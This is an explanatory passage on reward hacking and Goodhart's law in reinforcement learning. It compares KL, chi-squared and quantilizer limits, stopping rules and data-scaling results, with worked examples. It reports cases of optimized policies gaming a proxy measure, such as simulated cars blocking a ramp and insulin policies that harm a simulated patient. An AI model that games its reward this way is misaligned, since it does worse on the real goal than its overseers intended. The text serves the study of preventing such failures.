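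Reinforcement learning usually limits an average measure of how much optimization changes outcomes' probabilities, instead of capping the change for each outcome. If R is the factor by which optimization multiplies an outcome's probability, KL divergence is the average of log R over outcomes drawn from the optimized distribution, and chi-squared divergence is the average of R − 1 over the same distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 multiplies the probability of every outcome it keeps by 100, so its KL divergence is log 100, about 4.6 nats, and its chi-squared divergence is 99.

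Other distributions with the same divergence can be much more dangerous. The table shows the highest probability that each limit allows for a single bad outcome.

| Chance under the trusted distribution | Cap of 100 times | Chi-squared limit of 99 | KL limit of 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 32% | 75% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 38% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 25% |

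A KL limit that a quantilizer would just meet also allows a one-in-a-billion disaster to happen a quarter of the time. This is because KL depends on log R, and making an outcome a thousand times rarer multiplies R by a thousand but adds only 6.9 to log R.

A chi-squared limit also prevents the average of any quantity with finite variance under the trusted distribution from changing by more than √χ² standard deviations. A KL limit gives this kind of guarantee only for quantities with light tails, which is why KL penalties can fail when errors are heavy-tailed.

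In practice, a KL penalty may only make training stop earlier. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in reinforcement learning, they found that at a given distance from its starting point, a model trained with the penalty scored higher on the measure but did no better on the goal. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

### Why the trusted policy must already be capable

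*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a trusted policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The measure and the goal must have a positive correlation, r, across the situations and actions that the trusted policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a measure does worse on the goal than the trusted policy.

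This definition excludes measures that were never useful, such as the goal with its sign reversed. It also allows the measure to be wrong by any amount in situations the trusted policy never reaches. In the traffic simulation where Pan and colleagues found cars blocking the ramp, high average speeds correlate with short commutes as long as the controlled cars drive roughly like people. People hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation gives almost no information about what happens when a car does.

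The definition leads to a bound. Rescale M and G so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the trusted policy. Then

M = rG + √(1 − r²) × Z

where Z is the part of the measure that is uncorrelated with the goal. Z also has a standard deviation of 1, so optimization can raise its average by at most √χ². Any larger gain in M must come from G:

gain in G ≥ (gain in M − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

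Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the situations and actions that the two policies produce. Suppose r = 0.9, the measure is normally distributed and optimization keeps the top 20% of cases. The gain in M is 1.40 and χ² is 4, so the goal must improve by at least (1.40 − 0.87)/0.9, or 0.59 standard deviations. For the top 4%, the guaranteed improvement in the goal is almost zero, and for the top 1% the bound allows a loss of 1.9 standard deviations. If M and G were jointly normal, keeping the top 1% would raise the goal by 2.4 standard deviations, so the bound can be far below the actual improvement.

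Measuring divergence over situations as well as actions matters because small changes in actions can lead to very different situations. In one simulation, the goal is a diabetic patient's health, but the measure puts weight on the cost of insulin. An optimized policy can choose almost the same doses as the trusted one at every step, giving slightly less insulin on average, and still push blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues found that limiting only the change in actions failed to improve on the trusted policy in both this simulation and the pandemic one. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, limiting the change in actions is the same as limiting the change in both actions and situations.

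They compared several limits, training five times with each. The table gives the median true performance for the best limit on each task, where higher is better.

| Task | Trusted policy | No limit | Best limit | Trained on the goal itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
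| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

Limits prevented reward hacking on all four tasks. The best limit achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the goal itself in the traffic and blood sugar tasks, but only 21% in the pandemic task. Chi-squared limits usually matched or beat KL limits, though the best pandemic result used a KL limit. For the chatbot, the chi-squared limit scored 16.94 and the KL limit 16.81, a small difference given how much the KL results varied between runs.

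These figures somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because the researchers chose the strength of each limit by comparing true performance, which a developer who can't measure the goal can't do. The theory gives a recommended strength based on r, but estimating r also requires some direct measurements of the goal.

The guarantee's usefulness depends on how capable the trusted policy is. If the trusted policy is that of an untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor, another policy only has to do no worse than this to avoid reward hacking. The designer also can't check whether the measure tracks the goal during cooking or carrying boxes, because the untrained robot does neither. The bound doesn't apply to a policy that does things the trusted policy never does, and if the trusted policy does them only very rarely, χ² becomes very large.

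### When progress meets a constraint

A different approach is to stop optimizing once further progress on the measure could harm the goal. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving later steps less weight. With finitely many situations and actions, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and M and G each change at a constant rate in any given direction through it.

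A two-dimensional example shows how the goal can rise and then fall as the measure increases. An agent divides its effort between two activities, x and y. The measure is M = 2x + y and the goal is G = x + 2y. Neither activity can be negative, and x + y can be at most 10. Starting from zero, the agent raises M fastest by adding two units of x for each unit of y. It reaches the limit at x = 6.7 and y = 3.3, where M is 16.7 and G is 13.3. It can then raise M only by shifting effort from y to x. When all its effort goes to x, M has risen to 20 and G has fallen to 10.

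The measure M and the goal G increase in similar directions, so while the agent can move freely, raising one also raises the other. The constraint then forces the agent to turn in a direction that still raises M but lowers G, although neither formula changes at the limit. The recommendation system with a shared budget works the same way, but this example has straight lines instead of a curve.

The stopping rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the direction that raises M fastest and the direction that raises G fastest. The agent stops as soon as

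(increase in M) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (fastest possible rate for M)

If the agent moves at an angle φ to the best direction for M, M rises at cos φ times its fastest rate. The goal G can fall only if the agent's direction is more than 90° from the best direction for G, which requires φ + θ > 90°, or equivalently cos φ < sin θ. The paper's formal statement of the rule is correct, but its pseudocode reverses the inequality, which would make the agent stop immediately.

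In the example, θ is 36.9° and the fastest rate is 2.24, so the threshold is 1.34. M rises at 2.24 until the agent reaches the limit and at 0.71 afterwards. Because 0.71 is below the threshold, the agent stops at the limit, where G is highest.

The rule can also stop too early. Suppose the goal is instead G = 2.2x − 0.4y, which makes the same angle with M. It also equals 13.3 when the agent reaches the limit, but it would rise to 22 if the agent continued. The two goals improve identically up to the limit, so a rule that protects the first has to give up the later improvement in the second.

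Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this matters in small artificial problems, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They paired randomly chosen goals with measures at varying distances from them. In 19.3% of experiments, the goal rose at first and then fell. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment.

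The guarantee requires the true angle to be no larger than θ. If θ is too small, the rule may prevent nothing. Researchers can estimate the angle from checks of the goal, but the estimate has to cover every situation the optimized policy might reach. If the measure is accurate in familiar situations but badly wrong in a few that nobody has visited, an estimate from the familiar ones will be too small. A change of regime can therefore make this method fail, just as it can make a forecast from ordinary data fail.

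### How much optimization the data support

If developers limit optimization with a KL budget, they have to decide how large to make it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) links the answer to the amount of human preference data. In its formula, K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, not the measure:

gain in the goal ∝ √(smaller of K and log M)

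The logarithm comes from choosing the best of many candidates. If answers have independent, normally distributed goal values, the best of N answers is roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, which limits how good an answer can be identified from the data. A KL budget of K also limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations. The smaller limit applies, so the paper recommends increasing K in step with log M, which adds about 0.7 nats each time the data doubles.

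Adding data therefore helps very little. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by 40%. Doubling it from its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons.

To test the formula, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the goal and trained smaller ones, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on its preferences. The training data came from 1,000 prompts, with 300 pairs of answers to each. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each, and recorded the highest average goal value for each reward model. They also tried a method in which each answer's weight grows exponentially with its score.

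A curve based on √(log M) fitted the peaks well. Its R² (the share of variation it explains) was 0.970 to 0.992 for exact preferences and 0.947 to 0.963 for noisy ones, where about a third of the labels were different. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels, so the results support slow growth more clearly than the square root specifically. They mainly test how the peak depends on the data, not how data and KL budget combine.

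The smooth curve starts at 600 comparisons, but Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons didn't help. The two studies used different models, so the minimum useful amount of data may vary.

The theory also assumes no change of regime. Every answer's goal value comes independently from the same normal distribution, including answers that no comparison covers, so an optimizer that goes beyond the data should find average answers there, not unusually bad ones. The formula fitted even though the real reward distributions were somewhat skewed, but this doesn't test what happens if answers beyond the data are systematically worse. A KL budget based on log M shows how much useful selection the data can support, but it could still be too large to avoid a new regime.

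### Collecting fresh data along the way

Developers can also stop periodically, collect new human judgements of the current model's answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict how much this would help. The formula is G = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. If training covers the same total distance in k equal rounds, each round contributes

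(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k))

and adding up the rounds gives

G = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

Fresh data therefore add βd log k to the goal value over k rounds. With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 20, one round gives a goal value of 2.0, two rounds give 6.2 and four give 10.3. Without fresh data, the highest goal value at any distance would be about 3.1.

The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and it can't hold for very large k, since it implies that enough rounds would produce any goal value. The benefit comes entirely from β, which they attribute mostly to extremal Goodhart. The new data correct the reward model on the kinds of output the language model has moved toward, but don't reduce the part of the problem caused by ordinary noise.

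Constant α and β also mean that each new reward model is as accurate around the current model as the first was around the starting model. This may not hold if later answers are longer or more technical and people find them harder to judge. New comparisons would then repeat the measure's mistakes instead of correcting them.

Limiting each round of optimization separately can still allow a large total change. If each round's output becomes the trusted distribution for the next, and each round can make an outcome at most 100 times as likely, three rounds can make it up to a million times as likely. The original cap then guarantees little, so the process depends on checks between rounds to catch problems.

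Checking works better when harm done between checks can be undone. In the example where the goal drops from 5 to −4 as M goes from 5 to 6, someone who checks at 6 can go back to 5 and lose little. A fishery manager who raises the harvest rate past the tipping point also discovers the collapse soon, but returning to the previous rate doesn't restore the fish. Smaller steps would have reduced the overshoot, but any step past the tipping point causes the collapse. When a change is irreversible, a check has to detect some sign of danger before the change happens.

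Karwowski and colleagues suggest that developers could use the stopping rule based on angles to tell when they need more information about the goal. In the example with two activities, the agent could pause at the limit and ask about a small shift from y to x. Shifting one unit would lower the first goal by 1 and raise the second by 2.6, so even a rough answer would show whether to continue.

### When some optimization is better than none

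Marklund and colleagues argue for limits of this kind on theoretical grounds. In their catastrophe theorem, a safe measure must contain an amount of information about the goal that grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the greatest average chance of bringing about any single outcome.

A simplified version shows where this factor comes from. Suppose every outcome has one of a million labels, and the agent's environment will let it reach only outcomes with one label. The designer has to write the measure without knowing which label that will be. To be safe, the designer must make sure that the highest-scoring outcome under each label is a good one. If knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other, the designer has to supply the necessary information separately for each of the million labels.

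Besides the independence of outcomes, the theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment, that it maximizes the measure exactly, and that what the designer wants is independent of what the agent can bring about. The last assumption is doubtful, since people's preferences have developed partly in response to what they can achieve. The theorem also covers only measures that depend on outcomes alone. This excludes systems that learn to imitate people's actions, and quantilizers that stay close to human behaviour, since they take actions into account as well. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether the danger extends to systems that developers train for a limited time and then deploy without further learning.

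Their second main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that maximizes

λ × expected measure − KL divergence from a starting distribution

The starting distribution is spread evenly over the policies that look best without any information about the environment or the goal, and λ sets the optimization pressure. For any positive amount of information about the goal, some measure containing no more than that amount, with some positive λ, lets the agent do better than the starting policies. The result assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the starting policies differ in how well they turn out.

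When λ is close to 0, increasing it changes the average goal at a rate approximately equal to the covariance of M and G under the starting distribution. If that covariance is positive, a small enough amount of optimization raises the average goal, even if a large amount would be disastrous.

Suppose there are 1,000 starting policies. M and G are both 1 for 500 of them and both 0 for 499. For the last one, M is 5 and G is −10. The agent weights each policy by e^(λM).

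| λ | Average goal | Chance of choosing the bad policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.6% |
| 1 | −0.06 | 7% |
| 2 | −8.3 | 84% |

The agent does slightly better at λ = 0.4 than at λ = 0, but by λ = 1 it does worse than at λ = 0. The average measure rises throughout, so it does not show this decline.

Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that a suitable measure and a suitable λ exist. It doesn't apply to every measure a developer might have, and it gives no method for finding λ without observing the goal. The improvement may also be tiny, as it is here. The theorem therefore supports limiting optimization in principle, but it doesn't establish how much optimization is safe. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the measure while the agent works, using feedback from the designer and questions about outcomes the agent is unsure of, so that safety depends less on a measure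 fixed in advance.

### What a limit gives up

The cap that limits harmful actions also limits valuable ones. If researchers following their usual methods have a one-in-a-billion chance of proposing a cure for a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that imitates them has at most a one-in-ten-million chance. A smaller q raises this maximum, but it also raises the maximum chance of a rare disaster by the same factor. A chi-squared or KL limit allows larger increases in the probability of rare actions, including both the best ideas and the worst mistakes.

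The benefit lost by limiting optimization depends on how good the familiar options are. People already drive reasonably well in traffic, and limited optimization achieved most of the possible improvement there. In the pandemic simulation, the best policy was much better than anything close to the trusted one, and limiting optimization lost most of the benefit. Marklund and colleagues point out that very capable AI is promising mainly because it could do things people don't know how to do, and those are the things a trusted distribution is least likely to contain.

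Developers can extend the range over which they trust a measure by testing new actions where failure does no lasting harm and adding the successful ones to the trusted distribution. Where they can't test safely, they have to weigh the possible gain against the possible loss. Suppose someone has followed a measure M up to 5, where the goal G is also 5, and can either stop or go straight to M = 20. If the relation above 5 is G = M − 10, going on yields 10. If it is G = 10 − M, going on yields −10. Going on is better on average only if the first relation has a probability above 3/4, and data from below 5 can't show whether it does.
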